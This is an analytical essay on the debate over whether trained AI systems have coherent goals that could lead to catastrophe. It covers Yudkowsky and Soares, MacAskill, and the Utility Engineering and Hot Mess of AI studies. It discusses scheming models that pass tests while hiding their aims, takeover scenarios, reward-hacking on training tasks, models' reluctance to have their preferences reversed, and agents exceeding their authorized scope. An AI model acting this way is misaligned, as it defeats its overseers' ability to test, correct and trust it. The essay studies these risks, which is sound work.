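Yudkowsky and Soares presented the case to a general audience in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their central claim, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. They expect a mature AI's preferences to be "complicated" and "practically impossible to predict", so an objection to single-mindedness doesn't apply to their argument. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies the more important premise, that the AI will almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect.

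Yudkowsky and Soares support this premise partly by comparing AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, and it gave us a taste for sweetness that we now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. This would have been hard to predict from what natural selection favoured. Training likewise favours AIs that perform well, and the drives that make them do so may produce different behaviour once an AI can invent options its trainers never considered.

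In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares also ask whether such an AI would keep us as workers, trading partners or pets, and answer that it could find or make something better for each purpose. In the online supplement, they discuss the hope that an AI would care about humans at least a little. They worry that it could care about us in some way without wanting what is good for us. Pug breeders, for example, are fond of dogs, but many of the dogs they have produced can hardly breathe.

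In a review posted on X, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, criticized what he called the book's classic argument for expecting catastrophe, that very few possible goals are good for us while almost all give an AI reason to seek power. MacAskill replied that we can infer little about which goals an AI is likely to have from what most possible goals are like. Most directions in which he could fire a gun would miss the target, but we can infer little from this about his chances of hitting it when he aims. If one direction in a thousand hits the target, a random shot has a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting it, but a good marksman might still have a 95 per cent chance.

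Ngo's argument gives MacAskill some support here. If training favours simple goals, possible goals are not equally likely, so counting them is a poor way to estimate the risk. It would be better to ask whether the simplest goal that fits an AI's training is one we would want it to have.

One defender of the book answered that if the target is somewhere beyond the moon and MacAskill is aiming a musket, we can be confident that he will miss. The defender argued that human values are too complex for anyone to hit the target by luck, and that present training methods aren't accurate enough to hit it on purpose. Training an AI to imitate human behaviour, for example, would not be enough, because our behaviour comes from inconsistent drives. The defender concedes MacAskill's point about counting goals and rests the case on how well developers can aim. That is the right question, but the musket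 analogy only illustrates the claim that they aim badly and gives no evidence for it.

MacAskill thinks that developers can aim much better than evolution could, partly because they can test a model in a wide range of situations. Bensinger agrees that developers have tools evolution lacked, but doubts that these would be enough in a race to build superintelligence. He compares trust in gradual AI progress to a ruler's belief that his general can never stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, testing the general while a coup would fail doesn't reliably show what he will do once one could succeed.

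MacAskill also argued that an AI with bad goals might be safe if it disliked risk. Even a paperclip maximizer might prefer a guaranteed share of the world's resources to a takeover attempt that could fail. Suppose its utility is the logarithm of its share, and a failed attempt would leave it with a billionth of the total. With an even chance of taking everything, it would accept a guaranteed share as small as 0.003 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance it would hold out for at least about 13 per cent, and with a 99 per cent chance about 81 per cent.

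Bensinger answered that risk aversion restrains an AI only as long as seizing power is the risky option, and the example supports this. Deals look much more promising with an AI that is still fairly weak, if each side can trust the other to keep them.

MacAskill has put the existential risk from AI at roughly 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the definition, and calls the risk of a misaligned takeover "enormously important". He objects to the book's near-certainty, and asks how anyone can be so confident that all the work people might do, with help from AIs, would be insufficient. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also considers the book's thesis unproven, and the first of his three questions is how hard alignment will be. The fragility of value can't settle that question, because it concerns how much we would lose if developers got an AI's goals wrong,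 and getting them right could be easy even if few goals would be acceptable.

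## How single-minded trained AI systems are

MacAskill and Bensinger disagree about how well developers can give an AI the goals they intend, and this can only be tested on trained models. Whether a model's preferences are coherent is a separate question from whether its goal is simple. Researchers have tested coherence more directly than simplicity, but some of their experiments provide evidence about both.

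### Kayaks, parrots and carbon taxes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open language models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which of two outcomes they would prefer. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, the United States adopting a carbon tax, and an asteroid devastating the earth. The models had to answer with only "A" or "B". The researchers generally asked each question ten times and showed the options in both orders.

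They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Because models don't always give the same answer, each outcome gets an average utility and a spread, σ. The chance of choosing one outcome over another depends on the gap between their averages divided by their combined spread, √(σ₁² + σ₂²). If a kayak scores one point more than a pet parrot on average, and the combined spread is also one, the model should choose the kayak about 84 per cent of the time.

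Such a function predicted the choices of more capable models better. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes sampled. Random answers would produce circular preferences in 25 per cent, since two of the eight possible patterns among three outcomes are circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its prizes, as expected utility requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

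This is evidence for the coherence premise, and it is rather surprising, because it is hard to see why a developer would train a model to rank kayaks consistently against carbon taxes. It isn't evidence that the models have simple goals. A paperclip maximizer would do very well on all these tests by ranking outcomes according to how many paperclips they would lead to.

The experiments on exchange rates are better evidence about how simple a model's values are. Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of a good and found that the utility of N units often followed the formula a ln N + b, so each doubling of the quantity added the same amount of utility. They compared the curves for different goods and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring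 one country's people to another's when asked directly.

These preferences are ugly, but they cover many things, so they look more like those of the agent that valued music, forests and proofs than like those of a paperclip maximizer. This evidence is not proof, because many different choices can serve one hidden aim. A model whose only aim was to be released, for example, might choose whatever it predicted would please its testers. More capable models also had more similar utilities, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data. If that is right, the models probably learned this mixture of values from human writing.

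The team also tested whether models value some things as means to others. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings, and specified the chance of reaching each ending from each start. Larger models tended to value a starting point according to where it was likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when the team made the chances unrealistic, for instance by having hard work lower the chance of a promotion. The models therefore seem to have the kind of means-end preferences that instrumental convergence assumes, though valuing hard work because it can lead to a promotion is very different from seizing resources.

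Models of all sizes moderately liked outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion. Larger models generally disliked outcomes that gave it coercive power, though a few capable ones did not. Larger models were also less willing to accept futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, especially strong preferences. Bostrom's 2003 argument about rewriting a top goal would predict this reluctance, which appeared here even though the models have no obvious top goal. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

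### What a forced choice can't show

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" has no way to indicate that it is indifferent or finds the two outcomes impossible to compare. On close calls, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome "A" stood for, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". The researchers argue that this is how models express indifference, rather than a sign that they have no real preferences. When they averaged the answers over both orders of the options, so that "always A" counted as 50–50, the fitted utilities predicted the remaining choices much better.

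Their explanation is plausible for the close calls, but one of Thornley's preferential gaps could also produce the same pattern. Adding a small bonus to one option, like the dollar added to the Fabergé egg, would help distinguish the two. But *Utility Engineering* measures completeness by how decisive a model is across different versions of a question, which doesn't distinguish them. Its results therefore don't refute Thornley's claim that a capable agent could have such gaps.

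The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased them, changed the labels and placed them inside long software logs. The preferences are therefore unlikely to be the result of one prompt's wording, but they are still answers to a questionnaire. Even in the open questions, which are closer to ordinary use, the models only said what they would do, and the best of them often departed from their fitted utilities.

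One of the study's own results also counts against coherence. Given a choice between $1,000 now and more money later, GPT-4o discounted the future along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to, and larger models fitted this curve better than smaller ones. The researchers emphasise that such a curve gives considerable weight to the distant future, but it also makes plans unstable. Suppose a model divides a sum due in t months by 1 + 0.1t. It will choose $1,000 now over $1,080 in a month, because the later sum is worth only $982 to it. If both payments are a year further off, they are worth about $455 and $470, so it prefers the larger one. If it still discounts the same way when the year is up, it will switch back to the $1,000, and a trader could charge it a little for each switch. A test that checks for circular preferences among choices made on a single day would miss this.

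Developers can evidently also change a small model's stated preferences fairly easily, regardless of how larger models answer questions about having their own changed. The team trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 10,000 questions to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which another model played six citizens for each question. On new questions, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

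### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google Brain, proposed a "hot mess theory of intelligence", on which more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He argued that acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex. If so, building smarter machines is unlikely to produce a superintelligent paperclip maximizer.

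Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a survey he sent to his friends. One group ranked animals, AI models, famous humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub liked the survey but thought it too weak to support the conclusions.

The survey also mixed coherence with simplicity. Respondents judged how well one fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A later commenter pointed out that the first two questions make people think of something with a single goal, so a thermostat scores higher than Google. The results may show only that more intelligent things pursue more complicated goals, which most defenders of the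 risk argument already expect.

Critics also doubted that a messy agent is a safe one. In the forum discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one reader thought the argument needed the premise that only a more coherent agent can harm a less coherent one, and called that premise obviously wrong. In a later discussion, another reader illustrated the point with an imaginary civilization of orcas, who would much rather have a nematode worm as a neighbour than a human being, even though the worm may be more coherent. Jakub proposed asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings, since a lot of influence is dangerous if people can't choose what it is used for.

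### Consistent errors and random ones

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues replaced the opinions with measurements, in a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what happens when a model gets something wrong. It might make the same mistake each time, as a system with the wrong goal would, or a different mistake each time. Statisticians separate these by dividing error into two parts:

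error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their average. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as the variance divided by the total error. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and several models each answer it four times:

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
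|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong in the same way | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Right on average | 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Some of each | 11, 15, 11, 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| The same, with less bias | 9, 13, 9, 13 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |

The last model's error-incoherence is more than twice that of the model above it, even though the last model is much more accurate and its answers vary no more widely. This can happen because error-incoherence measures what kind of errors a model makes, not how many.

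The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software problems (SWE-bench), and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probability the model assigned to each answer. For software, they recorded which tests the model's code passed.

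In every setting, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had a clearly higher share of random error. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time. A paperclip maximizer's view of being disconnected would probably be steadier, because it would depend only on the paperclips at stake.

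Size had less consistent effects. Among the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, random errors made up a smaller share of the larger models' errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. As these networks got bigger, their bias (consistent error) fell faster than their variance (random error), so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

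Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post about the paper, they contrast the paperclip maximizer with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't think this makes AI safe. If the training objective is wrong, a more capable model will pursue the wrong thing more reliably, and they expect this kind of bias to dominate as the other errors shrink. If their results hold up, they therefore make inner misalignment, as in the squiggle version of the paperclip story, less likely, but not outer misalignment, as in the factory version.

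### Variance is not a measure of goals

RobertM (2026) made the sharpest criticism in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objecting that the "Hot Mess" paper defines incoherence technically but draws conclusions about incoherence in the ordinary sense. Under the technical definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. A superintelligence that hardly ever erred could count as very incoherent if its few errors were random, which should not reassure anyone. Another reader pointed out that unpredictability is sometimes the best policy. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, which a measure based on repeating the same move would count as noise.

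He also thought that the abstract reported the results on size selectively. For another family of models, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. A co-author of the paper replied under RobertM's post that more intelligent systems made more incoherent errors in two of the three settings in a summary chart. But those two were the 2023 survey and the artificial bowl task, so the evidence from ordinary language models is mixed at best. The revised blog post calls the relationship inconsistent, which seems fair.

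The finding about longer reasoning is stronger, but it has a possible explanation unrelated to goals. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that, on many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one. Longer attempts would then vary more in their answers because of the questions, whatever the models were like. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

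The authors conceded part of the criticism. One wrote that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They revised the blog post to make clear that they were measuring only the share of error that came from variance. But the author who defended the paper thought it would be good news if a very capable model's errors were nearly all random, because any unintended goal it pursued would then differ from one run to the next. This would make it harder for thousands of copies to work together against people, but it would help less if a single run could do irreversible damage.

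RobertM also complained that the paper rules out by assumption an AI that schemes against its makers. The author answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. That is true only if the test gives the schemer a reason to act. If a scheming model answers 1,000 test questions exactly as its trainers want, apart from a few careless slips, its bias will be close to zero and nearly all its error will be variance, so it will count as a hot mess on this measure.

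A commenter who defended the paper had a better argument for its relevance. He argued that if training produces a system that is very good at achieving things but has the wrong aim, as Yudkowsky and others fear, the system should fail in the same way each time, because it would reliably pursue that aim. His example was a video game agent that was supposed to collect a coin but had learned to run to the right. If the errors of capable models are mostly random, that counts somewhat against this fear. He thought the paper offers extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming, and that seems about right.

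*Utility Engineering* reports that larger models are more coherent, and *The Hot Mess of AI* reports that they sometimes aren't, mostly because the two papers define coherence differently. *Utility Engineering* combines repeated answers to each short question, which averages away much of the randomness that *The Hot Mess of AI* measures. A model could therefore have stable preferences and still make random errors on long tasks. Both matter to the risk argument, because stable preferences would give an AI something to pursue, while random errors would make it worse at pursuing anything, including a takeover.

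### Amodei's case against the single goal

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, accepts that powerful AI is dangerous but criticizes the argument that it will almost inevitably seek power. He thinks this argument has a hidden assumption that AI models must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, consequentialist way. His evidence against this is what researchers see in practice, which he considers much messier.

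Amodei's explanation starts from how companies make language models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge amount of human writing and picks up many humanlike motivations, or "personas". In post-training, the company shapes it into an assistant. Amodei writes that post-training is believed to select one or more of these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. This resembles Mitchell's idea of an upbringing, except that the model gets its upbringing from text. It also fits the finding that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, if the models learn from much the same writing.

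Amodei thinks such a model could still get into some strange psychological state that leads it to behave destructively, and to do so coherently. A persona can go wrong in training as well as in use. In a passage quoted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, a reader's notes on the essay, he describes an odd remedy for cheating on training tasks. Anthropic now tells a model to cheat whenever it can, because this will help the company understand its training environments. The model can then cheat and still think of itself as a "good person". If a company has to protect a model's self-image in this way, the model's values must depend partly on how it interprets its own behaviour, and nobody specified that interpretation in an objective.

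Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. People who already took the classic argument seriously were more divided. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thought the essay was good in many ways for readers who hadn't thought much about the subject, but saw major problems with it. A commenter on the forum copy of that post said it was false that Amodei had attacked a straw man, and quoted the passage about the hidden assumption.

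The charge is partly right. Amodei calls the assumption implicit, so he isn't claiming that anyone openly asserts it. But his phrase combines having a single goal, having a narrow goal, and being coherent, and a model can have one of these properties without the others. The five-premise argument requires coherence and a concern for consequences, but not a single or narrow goal. Personas are a good reason to doubt that a model has one narrow goal, but a weaker reason to doubt its coherence, since *Utility Engineering* found fairly consistent preferences in models made this way.

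Some defenders think the case for concern needs even less than this. One of RobertM's commenters compared humanity to an ant colony beside something much more capable. The commenter argued that if the more capable thing has any opinions about how the world should be, the ants' opinions won't matter for long, even if it has no grand project and leaves many of its aims half pursued. Another commenter cited Amodei's own description of powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and argued that such a country would have to be pretty good at pursuing long and complex goals to get anything useful done, and that companies are trying hard to build it.

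The second reply is strong against anyone who expects incoherence to protect us, because an AI can't be too muddled to carry out a dangerous plan and also organised enough to run a research programme for months. But being able to pursue a long project doesn't imply having one final goal of one's own. A contractor can spend two years building a bridge because somebody asked for it, then move on to a hospital. The important question for Amodei's position is whether the model treats its tasks this way or starts to treat finishing them as more important than the wishes of the people who set them. The agents that went beyond their authorized scope in 2026 suggest that the second possibility is real.

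### Systems that can change themselves

The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones. The author who defended the hot mess paper thinks its measurements should still apply. Many of the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's size and its errors have held from toy systems up to the most capable models, and he trusts such trends more than thought experiments. RobertM thinks it is unjustified to extend a trend from small models to superintelligence and then infer from it what a superintelligence would be like inside.

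The lack of a clear trend weakens the appeal to trends. Longer reasoning went with more random error everywhere, but the effect of model size depended on the task. A trend also holds only while systems stay similar in the relevant ways, and a system that reflects on itself would do something these models had no chance to do. The model started fresh on each of the 30 or more attempts at a question, so it couldn't compare its answers, notice conflicts and look for the cause.

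In one experiment in the paper, the researchers gave o4-mini the GPQA questions 320 times each and averaged its answers in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. If the same held for the last model in the table above, averaging 32 answers would reduce its variance from 4 to 0.125 and leave its squared bias at 1, so the random share of its error would fall from 80 per cent to about 11 per cent. This suggests that an AI that could run many copies of itself and compare their answers would make fewer errors, and that a larger share of the remaining errors would be consistent. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is often impractical for actions in the world, because an agent can't usually go back and try again. It could still compare plans before it acted.

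These results are less useful for predicting what happens when a model reflects on its values. A model can average its answers to a science question without changing what it is trying to do, but settling a conflict between its values may change those values. Ngo expects some pressure towards simpler values when this happens, but neither study tests this. The finding that larger models dislike having their preferences reversed suggests that they might try to keep their current values. That would be good if the values were decent, but it would also preserve bad ones, such as GPT-4o's view of American lives.

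A more direct test would be to show a model where its choices conflict, let it write a new rule for itself, train it on that rule, and repeat this many times. If it ended up ranking all 500 outcomes by one or two considerations, the argument from compression would have some experimental support. If it still cared about kayaks, poverty and carbon taxes for their own sake after a hundred rounds, Amodei would have better evidence than he has now. Either result would be more convincing if the model believed it would be bound by the rule it chose.
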